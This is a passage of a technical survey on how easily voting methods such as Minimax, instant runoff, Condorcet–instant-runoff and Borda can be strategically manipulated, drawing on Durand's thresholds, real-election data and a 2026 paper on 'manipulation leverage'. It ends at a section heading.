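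An older and more varied collection gives similar results. Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, analysed 168 real votes and rating exercises, with 3 to 14 candidates and between 10 and almost 300,000 voters. They include political elections in Dublin, Glasgow and several US cities, a 1976 wine tasting in Paris, and readers' ratings of comic books. The average manipulation rates were 9% for both instant runoff and Condorcet–instant-runoff, 37% for a two-round runoff, 56% to 58% for Minimax and Schulze, and around 90% for Borda.

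Durand warns that these averages depend on the mix of cases, because 75 of the 168 come from a single source. Comparing methods case by case avoids this problem. Minimax had a higher rate than Condorcet–instant-runoff in 62% of the cases and a lower rate in none.

One case was a prize for the best paper at a French computer-science conference, where 57 people graded five papers from 0 to 10. The winning paper beat its closest rival by about 36 votes to 21 and was the Condorcet winner no matter how Durand ordered the ties. Even so, a coalition could have defeated it under Schulze's method in at least 25%, and perhaps as many as 37%, of the random orderings. Under Condorcet–instant-runoff, a coalition could have defeated it in less than 1% of them.

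### Plans that everyone can follow

A coalition is easier to organise if all its members can cast the same ballot, or if each can put the challenger first, the sincere winner last, and the other candidates in their true order. In the 2023 computations, whenever a coalition could manipulate Minimax in the US elections, one of these two plans worked. For instant runoff and its relatives, more than 75% of the possible manipulations needed a more elaborate plan. In both the US elections and the film ratings, coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot could manipulate the Condorcet methods with an instant-runoff fallback in at most 1% of the profiles.

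Suppose 45 voters rank the candidates B-A-C, 28 rank them A-B-C and 27 rank them C-A-B, so A is the Condorcet winner. If all 45 of B's supporters instead report B-C-A, the ballots create a cycle and Minimax elects B. Condorcet–instant-runoff still elects A, because C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 55 to 45. Reporting C-B-A wouldn't help B's supporters either, because C would win outright.

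These 45 voters can succeed only by dividing their votes. If two of them report C-B-A and the other 43 report B-C-A, B gets 43 first places, C gets 29 and A gets 28. A drops out, and B beats C by 71 to 29. The plan works only if 2 to 16 of the voters report C-B-A, so the organisers have to decide who casts which ballot and explain to some of B's supporters why they should put B second.

In the film profiles with 11 films, an average of about five of the ten losing films could have won through some coalition under Schulze's method, compared with about eight under Borda and 0.3 under both instant runoff and Condorcet–instant-runoff. So where manipulation is possible under Schulze, several groups may each be able to elect a different film, and the rankings alone do not determine which group would succeed.

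The same computations measured how bad the result could get. If three films have totals of 4,000, 3,500 and 2,000 stars, choosing the second film instead of the first loses 500 of the 2,000 stars between best and worst, or 25%. When the least popular film that any coalition could elect wins, the average loss in both collections is at most 2% for instant runoff and its relatives, and higher for every other method. These averages include the profiles that nobody can manipulate, where the only loss comes from the method's own choice of winner.

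### Fifty-four methods and rated politicians

Green-Armytage and colleagues compared 54 voting methods on three-candidate elections from six sources. Most of the elections based on real opinions come from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate their politicians. Every set of three politicians in a survey becomes an election among the respondents who rated all three. The 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 give 126,637 elections. The American National Election Studies, which ask similar questions about US politicians, provide another 847. The other four sources are probability models with 99 voters.

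Because respondents gave ratings, the researchers could also check how often each method elects the candidate with the highest total rating if everyone votes sincerely. These are the results for some of the methods in the German surveys:

| Method | Manipulation rate | Elects the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet–instant-runoff | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
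| Nanson (weak version) | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Black | 23.1% | 95.2% |
| Borda | 37.7% | 95.4% |

Minimax and Nanson have almost the same rate, as expected, because the same conditions protect both when there are only three candidates. Black's method does slightly worse than plurality, so always electing the Condorcet winner does not by itself make a method hard to manipulate.

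Coalitions can manipulate a three-candidate plurality race exactly when there is no pair-safe winner. The difference between plurality and Minimax therefore shows that in about 7% of these elections, Minimax was immune to coalitions even though there was no pair-safe winner. The film data had hardly any such profiles.

The last column shows that when voters are sincere, Condorcet–instant-runoff elects the highest-rated candidate almost as often as the other Condorcet methods, despite its extra resistance to manipulation. This is because a Condorcet winner nearly always exists, and all the Condorcet methods then elect that candidate. Resisting manipulation and electing the highest-rated candidate do conflict in more extreme methods. Range voting always elects the highest-rated candidate if voters are sincere, but coalitions could manipulate it in 82% of the elections. If officials draw one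 ballot at random and elect its first choice, nobody can gain by misreporting, but the highest-rated candidate wins only 52% of the time.

The methods rank in much the same order in most of the sources. Resistance scores from the German and American surveys have a correlation of 0.99. Impartial culture is the outlier, and its correlation with the German results is 0.57. In Green-Armytage's simulations with this model, the rate for Minimax was already 95% with 99 voters and three candidates.

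The advantage of an instant-runoff fallback again nearly disappears when voters and candidates have positions on a single line. With six candidates on a line, Green-Armytage found that coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot could manipulate Woodall's method in 62% of elections and Minimax in 69%. With four dimensions of opinion, they could do so in 6.5% and 48% of elections, respectively.

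Green-Armytage and colleagues doubt that voters and candidates in elections for public office lie along a line, because then only the two outermost candidates would be anyone's last choice, and real rankings are more varied. The low rates for instant runoff in the US ballots support their view.

### Burying against compromising

A single manipulation rate hides what kind of insincere ballot a method rewards. In another set of simulations, Green-Armytage tested the two kinds separately. For each losing candidate B, everyone who prefers B to the winner either only buries the winner in last place or only compromises by putting B first. The profiles in this table come from the American surveys between 1968 and 2008:

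| Candidates | Minimax: any plan | Minimax: burying only | Minimax: compromising only | Instant runoff: any plan | Instant runoff: compromising only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.0% | 20.9% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 27.2% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 33.4% | 2.3% | 13.2% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 56.8% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 13.8% |

Instant runoff needs no column for burying, which never works there, and compromising rarely works under Minimax because sincere cycles are rare.

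With three candidates, coalitions could manipulate plurality in about 29% of these elections, nearly the same rate as for Minimax, but always by compromising. Replacing plurality with Minimax would thus hardly change how often a coalition could manipulate a three-way race, but it would change the strategy the coalition has to use.

Regular compromising keeps two large parties in place, because supporters of smaller parties learn to abandon their own parties. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that the long-run effects of burying are much less well understood, since common single-winner methods do not reward it. Experience with plurality is therefore a poor guide to how voters would behave under Minimax.

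Burying alone and compromising alone account for at most 21.7 of the 28 percentage points in the first row. In most of the remaining cases, the coalition must do both at once. Consider these 100 voters:

| Voters | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | B-A-C |
| 12 | C-B-A |
| 15 | C-A-B |
| 25 | A-C-B |
| 13 | A-B-C |

A is the Condorcet winner, and 47 voters prefer B to A. If the 35 B-A-C voters bury A by reporting B-C-A, C beats A by 62 to 38 and B by 52 to 48, so C becomes the Condorcet winner and wins. For B to win under Minimax, at least six of the twelve C-B-A voters must also compromise by putting B first. If all twelve do, B beats C by 60 to 40, and B's loss to A is the narrowest of the three defeats.

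### What a coalition could do and what voters would do

The standard definition also ignores whether a coalition would hold together. The program counts the election in that example as manipulable because all 47 members of the coalition prefer B to A. But once 35 of them have buried A, the other twelve, who rank the candidates C-B-A, can elect C, their favourite, by voting sincerely, which leaves the 35 with their last choice. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention that a finer measure could exclude such unstable coalitions. They also suggest taking account of how many voters a plan needs, how much room for error it leaves, how strongly the voters care, and how easily others could block it.

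They say that their rates describe what is logically possible, and that how often people would actually manipulate is a much harder question. They assume that more opportunities lead to more manipulation, other things being equal, but other things seldom are. As the earlier 100-voter election showed, a burying campaign under Minimax may need three-quarters of a candidate's supporters to take part, and it can backfire. A rate of 15% or 57% is therefore not a forecast that 15% or 57% of elections would be manipulated.

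The objection weakens the comparison between methods less. Opportunities are rarer under Condorcet–instant-runoff than under Minimax, and most of them require the coalition to divide its votes among different ballots, whereas under Minimax its members can usually all cast the same ballot. The lower rate could have been misleading if Condorcet–instant-runoff had been the method with the simpler plans.

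It is hard to tell from real ballots how many voters would try to manipulate an election. The US voters in these collections had nothing to gain from burying, and the film users were not electing anything. The most promising evidence among the 168 cases is eight votes of the Debian project, a community of software developers, because Debian uses Schulze's method, under which burying can work. But as Durand notes, nobody can tell from a ballot whether the voter was sincere. The analysis therefore has to treat these ballots, like all the others, as sincere. If some were not, the true preferences behind them may have been easier or harder to manipulate than the computed rates suggest.

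### Regret after the election

Durand argues that manipulability is a problem even when nobody tries to manipulate. The argument distinguishes manipulation, the act of voting insincerely, from manipulability, the fact that doing so would have worked, and Durand sums it up in the heading "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad." On this view, the worst case is one in which nobody manipulates and many voters discover later that they should have.

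Durand's main illustration is again the French presidential election of 2002. The right-wing candidate Jacques Chirac led the first round with 19.9%, ahead of the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen on 16.9% and the left-wing Lionel Jospin on 16.2%. Thirteen other candidates shared the rest. Chirac then beat Le Pen in the second round with 82.2%. Some polls at the time suggested that Jospin would have won a second round against any opponent. If they were right, a majority preferred Jospin to Chirac and could have elected Jospin in the first round by all voting for him.

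Durand argues that, besides the loss of trust, the result loses legitimacy whatever one thinks of strategic voting. If Chirac was the rightful winner, more skilful opponents could have taken the victory from him, and if Jospin was, sincere voting failed to elect him.

This argument also leads Durand to reject the hope that computational difficulty will protect elections. Durand thinks that if sincere ballots do not give a stable result, it is better for voters to be able to reach one easily. The thesis gives an extreme example in which 25 voters all rank 26 candidates from Z (best) down to A (worst). Each voter votes against one candidate, the candidate with the fewest votes against wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If everyone sincerely votes against A, the winner is B, whom all 25 voters rank second to last. To elect Z, their unanimous favourite, 24 of them must vote insincerely,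 each against a different candidate, so making this harder to work out would help nobody.

However, regret is a weaker argument against Minimax than against the French system. If the polls were right, the French voters who could have changed the result in 2002 were a majority, and they missed the chance to elect a candidate who would have beaten every rival. When a Condorcet method elects a sincere Condorcet winner, the voters who prefer any particular rival are always a minority. They regret missing a chance to defeat a candidate whom most voters preferred to theirs, and their plan would have worked only if that majority had not responded. This makes their disappointment, though real, harder to call an injustice.

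Such regret can still matter because elections repeat. Where officials publish the ballots, anyone can run a program like SVVAMP and announce that a few thousand buriers would have been enough to change the result. The loser's supporters then have a plan for the next election, and the winner's supporters have a reason to cast insincere ballots in defence.

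## How strong a favourite must be: thresholds in large electorates

In both the US elections and the film ratings, Minimax is easier to manipulate than Condorcet–instant-runoff and harder than Nanson's or Black's method. Counting manipulable profiles does not explain this order, but Durand explains much of it with a probability model that has one adjustable number, the strength of the leading candidate. For each method, he works out how strong that candidate must be before coalitions almost always fail.

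### When there is no favourite

Impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely, gives no candidate an advantage. Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, fixed the number of candidates, let the number of voters grow and allowed coalitions of any size. The manipulation rate tends to 1 under Minimax and under every method that awards points by position on the ballot (such as plurality and Borda) except anti-plurality.

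Suppose 60,000 voters rank A, B and C at random, and A wins under Minimax. Each of the six rankings has about 10,000 voters, within a hundred or so, and about 30,000 voters prefer B to A. If those 30,000 all report B-C-A, only the 20,000 or so voters who rank A first still rank A above C. The lowest pairwise tally is then about 20,000 for both A and C and about 30,000 for B, so B wins. Random variation would have to change these tallies by thousands of votes for A to still win, but in a random electorate this large it changes them by only hundreds.

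Under instant runoff, by contrast, A's safety depends on small chance differences in first places. In the same electorate, each candidate gets 20,000 first places on average. If A has 20,100, the other two share 39,900, so B's supporters cannot lift both of them above A, and A survives the first round. If A has 19,900, the other two share 40,100, and a few hundred voters who rank A last can divide their first places so that A is eliminated.

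De Panafieu and colleagues prove that, in large random electorates, instant runoff is almost always immune when there is a super Condorcet winner and almost always manipulable when there is none. They calculate the resulting limits for up to 14 candidates:

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the manipulation rate | 16.9% | 34.7% | 49.9% | 62.2% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% |

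The limit is below 100% for any number of candidates, but approaches it as candidates are added. The condition for a super Condorcet winner must hold in every group of candidates that includes the winner, which means 3 groups with three candidates and 8,191 with fourteen. The limits for Condorcet–instant-runoff cannot be higher, because adding a majority test to instant runoff never gives a coalition a new way to manipulate the result.

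This result depends on eliminating candidates one at a time. With three candidates, a runoff between the top two has the same limit as instant runoff, but with four or more its limit is 100%. With four candidates, A has about a quarter of the first places, and half the voters prefer B to A. If 70% of that half put B first and the other 30% put C first, B has 35% of the first places and C has 27.5%. A misses the runoff, and B narrowly beats C.

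### What a small coalition can do

Kim and Roush's coalitions may include half the electorate. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, limits the number of manipulators instead. Under impartial culture, the chance that a coalition of at most *s* voters can manipulate an election with *n* voters is of the order of

min(*s*/√*n*, 1).

The coalition size needed for a given chance of success grows roughly with the square root of the electorate. This holds for plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Copeland, with any fixed number of candidates. When *n* voters choose at random between two candidates, the margin is typically about √*n* votes. A coalition of *s* voters can change the margin by at most 2*s*, so it can affect the result only if the margin is that small. In an electorate 100 times larger, a coalition therefore needs to be only ten times larger for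 a similar chance of success.

Durand points out that the formula cannot rank the methods because it is the same for all of them. It leaves out a constant factor for each method, and Xia warns that such factors may grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

Xia's result also covers some electorates in which voters differ systematically. For example, the formula still holds if one type of voter tends towards certain rankings and an equally common type tends equally strongly towards the rest, because their tendencies cancel out. But when the expected result is not close to a tie, the chance of success for any coalition below some fixed share of the electorate shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

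### Why impartial culture exaggerates the danger

In most real elections, some candidate is clearly stronger than the rest. Almost all the US and film profiles have a Condorcet winner, whereas under impartial culture the share of elections without one approaches a positive limit as the electorate grows. The manipulation rates differ even more. With eleven candidates, the manipulation rate for instant runoff has a limit of 91% under impartial culture, but it is below 12% in the film profiles with eleven films.

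Impartial culture is useful as a worst case, but one in which nearly every method scores 100% does not help anyone choose between methods.

### One ranking that stands out

In 1967 Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed a small change to impartial culture. Researchers now call the resulting model the Perturbed Culture. Each voter adopts a shared reference ranking with probability *t* and otherwise draws a ranking at random. If the reference ranking is A-B-C-D-E and *t* is 0.18, about 18% of voters adopt it, and the rest spread evenly over all 120 rankings of the five candidates, including A-B-C-D-E.

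A is now the favourite. For any positive *t*, however small, the chance that A is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as the electorate grows. Williamson and Sargent used this result to argue that majority cycles might be rare in practice.

Durand proves that each standard ranking method also has a threshold value of *t*. As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it. This happens because the mix of ballots in a large electorate is almost always close to the expected mix. A coalition that could manipulate the expected mix with votes to spare can therefore almost always manipulate the real one, while a coalition that would fall clearly short almost always fails.

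Three expected shares are enough to find the thresholds of most Condorcet methods:

- A share *t* + (1 − *t*)/2 of voters prefer A to a given rival.
- A share (1 − *t*)/2 prefer that rival to A.
- A share *t* + (1 − *t*)/3 prefer A to both of two given rivals, because a third of the random voters rank A highest of the three.

A is pair-safe if more voters prefer A to any two rivals than prefer either of those rivals to A:

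*t* + (1 − *t*)/3 > (1 − *t*)/2, which simplifies to *t* > 1/7.

A is resistant if more than half the voters prefer A to any two rivals:

*t* + (1 − *t*)/3 > 1/2, which simplifies to *t* > 1/4.

A is set-safe if the excess against each rival is larger than the sum of the shortfalls against the others. The excess is *t*/2 of the electorate. With *q* candidates there are *q* − 2 shortfalls, each equal to (1 − 4*t*)/6 as long as *t* is below 1/4, so the condition becomes

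*t*/2 > (*q* − 2)(1 − 4*t*)/6, which simplifies to *t* > (*q* − 2)/(4*q* − 5).

A super Condorcet winner needs more than 1/*k* of the first places in any group of *k* candidates. A's expected share is *t* + (1 − *t*)/*k*, which exceeds 1/*k* for every positive *t*. The threshold is therefore zero for instant runoff and the Condorcet methods built on it.

The threshold of 1/7 also follows from counting buriers. To elect B under Minimax, B's supporters must reduce A's tally against C from a share (1 + *t*)/2 to (1 − *t*)/2, so a share *t* of the electorate must bury A under C. Only voters who rank B above A and A above C can do so, and they make up (1 − *t*)/6 of the electorate. With 60,000 voters and *t* = 0.1, B's supporters need 6,000 buriers and have 9,000 available. At *t* = 1/7 the two numbers are equal. The number of buriers needed grows in proportion to the electorate, unlike under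 impartial culture, so a coalition of a few hundred has almost no chance in a large electorate.

These conditions guarantee safety above the thresholds. Durand also shows that below them a successful plan almost always exists, so each threshold is exact for the methods in its row:

| Method | Threshold with *q* candidates | *q* = 3 | *q* = 5 | *q* = 10 | Limit for large *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
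| Instant runoff, Condorcet–instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Runoff between the top two | (*q* − 3)/(5*q* − 3) | 0 | 0.091 | 0.149 | 0.200 |
| Nanson, Baldwin, Kemeny–Young | (*q* − 2)/(4*q* − 5) | 0.143 | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| Black | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Plurality | (*q* − 2)/(3*q* − 2) | 0.143 | 0.231 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
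| Borda | (*q* − 2)/(*q* + 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.727 | 1 |

No Condorcet method can have a threshold above 1/4, because a resistant winner is safe under all of them. Copeland's method also has a threshold of 1/4 with five or more candidates. With three candidates, any cycle leaves all of them tied under Copeland, so the tie-break determines the winner. The threshold is then zero if ties are broken by instant runoff and 1/4 if they are broken by Borda.

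The model also explains why Viennot's method is manipulable about as often as Minimax in the real data, even though a pair-safe winner does not protect Viennot's method. To defeat A, B's supporters must make A one of the two candidates with the fewest first places, so that A faces an elimination contest. When three candidates are left, B can have at most (1 − *t*)/2 of the first places and A has *t* + (1 − *t*)/3. The plan works if B has more first places than A. This is the same comparison as for Minimax, so the threshold is again 1/7.

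### Five candidates and a moderate favourite

With five candidates and *t* = 0.18, the favourite is strong enough for some methods and too weak for others. In an electorate of 6,000, the expected ballots give A 3,540 votes against each rival, so 2,460 voters prefer B to A. Suppose all 2,460 bury A by reporting B-C-D-E-A. Each row gives a candidate's votes against each rival:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Borda score |
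|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3,540 | 2,720 | 2,720 | 2,720 | 11,700 |
| B | 2,460 | – | 4,360 | 4,360 | 4,360 | 15,540 |
| C | 3,280 | 1,640 | – | 4,770 | 4,770 | 14,460 |
| D | 3,280 | 1,640 | 1,230 | – | 4,770 | 10,920 |
| E | 3,280 | 1,640 | 1,230 | 1,230 | – | 7,380 |

A now loses to C, D and E, so there is no Condorcet winner. The methods respond differently:

- Minimax elects A, whose lowest tally is 2,720, against 2,460 for B.
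- Split Cycle elects A, because A's losses are by 560 votes each and A's win over B is by 1,080.
- Instant runoff elects A. B has 2,460 first places, A has 2,064, and C, D and E have 492 each. After the last three drop out, A beats B by 3,540 to 2,460.
- Nanson's method elects B. The average Borda score is 12,000, so it removes A together with D and E, and B beats C.
- Kemeny–Young elects B, because A's three losses add up to 1,680, which is more than the 1,080 by which B loses to A.
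- Plurality elects B by 2,460 to 2,064.
- Black's method and Borda elect B, who has the highest Borda score.

Under the first three methods no other plan would work either, since *t* is above their thresholds. Baldwin's method has the same threshold as Nanson's, 0.20, but this plan fails against it because the method removes E, D and C in turn, and A then beats B. To elect B, the coalition has to divide its votes. If 690 members report B-C-D-E-A, 690 report B-E-D-C-A and 1,080 report E-D-C-B-A, then C, D and E each have 12,000 points, B has 12,300 and A is eliminated first with 11,700. B then beats each of the others.

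A real sample would differ a little from these numbers. Under Minimax, A is safe from B by 260 votes, and chance typically changes that difference by about 70. With 600,000 voters, the difference is 26,000 and chance changes it by only about 700, so the transition becomes sharper as the electorate grows.

The closer *t* is to the threshold, the larger the electorate must be before the threshold is a good guide. Durand (2025) simulated plurality elections with four candidates, where the threshold is 0.2. According to curves fitted to the results, halving the manipulation rate takes about 70 more voters when *t* is 0.30 and about 3,500 more when *t* is 0.21. Exactly at the threshold, the simulated rate seems to settle between 0 and 1. This fits the intermediate limits that de Panafieu and colleagues found for instant runoff under impartial culture, where *t* and the threshold are both 0.

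### Does the order match real elections?

Nobody knows the value of *t* for a real election, and Durand does not estimate it. He compares the order of the thresholds with the order of the observed manipulation rates. With five candidates, the two orders match closely in both the US elections and the film ratings, although coalitions could manipulate the film profiles far more often.

In a simple reading of the model, elections differ mainly in how strong the favourite is, and a method's manipulation rate is the share of elections in which the favourite falls below that method's threshold. A collection of elections with weaker favourites therefore has higher rates under every method, but the methods rank in the same order.

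Part of the agreement does not test the model, however, because Minimax, Nanson and Black would come out in the same order under any model. Their observed rates closely follow the pair-safe, set-safe and resistant conditions, which are increasingly strict.

Predictions that don't follow from these conditions are better evidence. According to the thresholds, a top-two runoff should become more manipulable than Minimax once there are more than nine candidates, which is close to the seven or eight in the film data. Plurality should become more manipulable than Black's method beyond six candidates, and in the film data it eventually does.

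The model's predictions are less accurate for two other methods. Bucklin's method counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some candidate is on more than half the ballots. Its threshold is (*q* − 2)/(2*q* − 2), or 0.375 with five candidates. Compared with the other methods, it is more manipulable than predicted with three films and less manipulable with more films. Coombs' method repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. Its threshold is (*q* − 1)/(3*q* − 1), or about 0.286 with five candidates, but it is consistently more manipulable than predicted.

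Durand traces both failures to the lower places on the ballot. In real elections, popular candidates usually get few last places, but in the Perturbed Culture, A gets the same number as B, C and D, and only E gets more. Second places are also odd, because all the extra ones from the reference ranking go to B. Methods that count only first places or head-to-head results are less affected.

### What a single favoured ranking leaves out

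Under the Perturbed Culture, the voters who do not adopt the reference ranking are spread evenly across the possible rankings, so they never form a large rival camp. In a large electorate, the Condorcet winner therefore almost always has the most first places as well. Such an electorate almost never has a race like the one between Red, Purple and Blue, in which the Condorcet winner, Purple, has the fewest first places.

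This matters most for the threshold of zero. Instant runoff protects a favourite with many first places, as every favourite in the model has. Purple doesn't have many first places, and candidates like Purple are common when opinions fall along a single line, so an instant-runoff fallback has little advantage over Minimax in that case.

Such favourites seem to be uncommon in the US and film data. Durand finds a super Condorcet winner in 96% of the US profiles and 94% of the film profiles. Among profiles where instant runoff is immune, the share with a super Condorcet winner is more than 99% in the US data and 98% in the film data. But the US elections all used instant runoff, which may have influenced who chose to run, and films do not campaign along a political line.

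Durand expects other models with one strong candidate to lead to similar conclusions. Preliminary work with the Mallows model also gives instant runoff a threshold of zero. In that model, ballots closest to one shared ranking are the most common, so voters rank the favourite last less often than the other candidates. This might correct the predictions for Coombs' method. Durand leaves testing this, and testing a model that places voters and candidates in a political space, to future work.

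## How many honest votes one lie is worth

Manipulation rates and Durand's thresholds both depend on a collection of elections or a probability model. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither. It is the number of extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot needed to help that voter as much as their best insincere ballot would.

The manipulation leverage of a method is the smallest number *k* such that, in every election with *n* voters, adding *k* or more copies of a voter's sincere ballot gives that voter a result at least as good as any they could have got by voting insincerely without the copies. A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, and the definition uses the order that gives the highest leverage.

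The words "or more" matter because additional sincere ballots can backfire. Berker and colleagues give an instant-runoff election with 27 voters, one of whom ranks the candidates A-B-C-D-E. D wins, but this voter can elect C with an insincere ballot. Between two and six sincere copies do better, because D is eliminated before A and D's ballots help to elect B. With 8 to 18 copies, B is eliminated before A, who then loses to E, the voter's last choice. A doesn't win until there are about 20 copies.

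### Borda: two ballots, however many voters

Suppose 21 voters cast these sincere ballots under Borda, and alphabetical order breaks ties:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | A-B-C-D |
| 10 | B-A-C-D |
| 1 | B-C-A-D |

B wins with 53 points against 51 for A. If one A-B-C-D voter buries B by reporting A-C-D-B, B drops to 51 points and A wins the tie. One additional A-B-C-D ballot would not be enough, because B would still lead 55 to 54. Two such ballots would produce a tie at 57, which A wins.

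With 100 voters in each of the first two rows, B leads by 503 to 501, and two sincere copies still match the insincere ballot. A sincere ballot puts a candidate at least one point ahead of anyone ranked lower, and no ballot can put a candidate more than *q* − 1 points ahead, where *q* is the number of candidates. Voting insincerely instead of sincerely therefore gains at most *q* − 2 points on a rival, and *q* − 2 sincere copies gain at least as many. Berker and colleagues prove that Borda's leverage is never more than *q* − 2, and is exactly *q* − 2 when *n* is even. The example shows that the leverage is also *q* − 2, which is 2, for 21 voters and four candidates.

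### Minimax: why the figure grows with the electorate

The next election, adapted from the construction that Berker and colleagues use for Minimax, also has 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C-D |
| 6 | B-D-C-A |
| 7 | D-C-A-B |
| 7 | C-B-D-A |

B beats D by 7, D beats C by 5 and C beats B by 7. A loses to all three. C wins because its worst loss is the smallest. If the first voter swaps their last two candidates and reports A-B-D-C, C's loss to D grows to 7. B, C and D then tie, and if the tie-breaking order is B, C, D, A, the voter gets their second choice, B, instead of their third, C.

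Sincere copies take much longer to help:

| Additional A-B-C-D ballots | A's worst loss | B's worst loss | C's worst loss | D's worst loss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 | C |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 12 | C |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 | C |
| 13 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 | C, on the tie-break |
| 14 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | A |

Each copy helps B against C, but it also helps C against D, so B never catches up with C. The voter gets a better result only when A wins, and the other 20 voters all rank A below C and D, so the number of copies needed is proportional to the size of the electorate. If the three groups have 66, 67 and 67 members instead, the same swap is worth 134 copies.

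With *n* voters and *q* candidates, the leverage of Minimax is roughly (*q* − 2)*n*/(*q* − 1). Berker and colleagues prove a lower bound of (*q* − 2)(*n* − 2)/(*q* − 1) + 1 for four or more candidates when *n* − 2 is divisible by *q* − 1. This bound doesn't cover 21 voters and four candidates, but the example shows that the leverage in that case is at least 14, and their upper bound shows that it is at most 15.

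### Black's method and the majority test

Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Its leverage is *n* − 1 when *n* is odd and there are at least four candidates. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A-B-C-D, ten rank them B-C-D-A and ten rank them C-D-A-B. A, B and C form a cycle, so C wins on Borda points, with 51 to B's 32. If the first voter compromises by reporting B-A-C-D, B has 11 of the 21 first places and wins as the Condorcet winner.

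Sincere copies strengthen A against B as well as B against C, so the cycle remains. With 18 copies, C still wins with 69 points, against 68 for B and 67 for A. With 19, all three have 70 points, and the tie-break may favour C. With 20, A has 21 of the 41 first places and wins. Every method that always elects a majority's first choice has a leverage of at most *n* − 1, because adding that many copies of any voter's ballot gives that voter's favourite a majority of first places.

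Adding a majority test to Borda raises the leverage from 2 to 20 in an electorate of 21, although the test never gives coalitions a new opportunity to manipulate the result. In this election, the eleven voters who prefer B to C can already elect B under plain Borda if they all report B-A-D-C, but with the test, a single one of them can elect B.

### Every Condorcet method: elections with two kinds of ballot

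When *n* is odd, no Condorcet method has a leverage below (*n* − 1)/2. For 21 voters, the proof starts from a larger election in which ten voters rank the candidates A-B-C, ten rank them B-C-A and ten rank them C-A-B. Whoever wins, one group ranks the winner last. If C wins, for example, that group is the A-B-C voters.

If nine of the ten A-B-C voters are removed from the 30-voter election that C wins, 21 voters remain. If the last A-B-C voter then reports B-C-A, there are eleven B-C-A ballots and ten C-A-B ballots, so a majority ranks B first and every Condorcet method elects B. Adding nine sincere A-B-C ballots instead would restore the 30-voter election, which C wins. The leverage is therefore at least 10, whatever rule the method uses for cycles. If A or B wins the 30-voter election, the same argument works for another group of voters.

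The argument assumes only that the method treats all voters alike and, when there are only two kinds of ballot, elects the first choice of the larger group. Instant runoff and Coombs' method meet these conditions, so the bound covers them too. For even *n*, Berker and colleagues prove a weaker bound of about a third of the electorate for Condorcet methods.

Some methods, such as Copeland's, treat candidates alike and use only who beats whom. If such a method also elects the favourite of a lone voter, its leverage is at least *n* − 2. In the 21-voter election above, adding up to 18 A-B-C ballots leaves the cycle unchanged, so A, B and C stay tied and the tie-break may pick C every time. Electing from the Smith set has the same weakness once voters know the tie-breaking order, although it resists manipulation by voters who compare tied sets cautiously.

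| Method | Manipulation leverage | 21 voters, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | *q* − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up | 10 |
| Any Condorcet method, *n* odd | (*n* − 1)/2 to *n* − 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Minimax | about (*q* − 2)*n*/(*q* − 1) | 14 or 15 |
| Copeland | *n* − 2 or *n* − 1 | 19 or 20 |
| Black, instant runoff | *n* − 1 | 20 |
| Anti-plurality | infinite | infinite |

Anti-plurality is at the bottom because a sincere ballot never helps a voter's first choice against their second. If everybody ranks the candidates A-B-C, neither A nor B has any last places, and B may win the tie-break however many more A-B-C ballots are cast. If a single voter reports A-C-B instead, B gets a last place and A wins.

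### Why Borda's figure is the lowest possible

Berker and colleagues also prove a bound that applies beyond Condorcet methods. If a method treats all voters alike, allows any candidate to win, and has a leverage cap that holds however many people vote, that cap must be at least *q* − 2, which Borda achieves.

Under Borda scoring with four candidates, one insincere ballot can be worth three sincere ones. An A-B-C-D ballot puts A one point ahead of B, B one ahead of C, and C one ahead of D, so A leads D by three points. A voter who truly ranks A just above B can give A that three-point lead over B by moving B to last place, which has the same effect on A's lead over B as the voter's own sincere ballot plus two more. If the points were spaced less evenly over the same three-point range, at least one of the steps would be smaller, and a voter could exaggerate it by more than a factor of three.

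The proof shows that something similar is true of every method that meets the conditions. Near an election in which all *q* candidates are almost tied, each ballot has a measurable effect on each pair of candidates, and these effects must cancel around a loop of all the candidates. The hard part is showing that such an election always exists. Berker and colleagues do this with Sperner's lemma, a theorem about colouring the corners of triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

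The theorem needs each of its conditions. For example, a method that ignores all but three fixed candidates and applies Borda to those has a leverage of 1, but the other candidates can never win. The theorem leaves open whether some method's leverage could grow slowly, perhaps like √*n*, and stay below Borda's when there are many candidates and few voters. Plurality already has lower leverage than Borda in that situation. With 10 voters and 100 candidates, plurality's leverage is 5 and Borda's is 98.

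### Why the frequency studies rank Borda so differently

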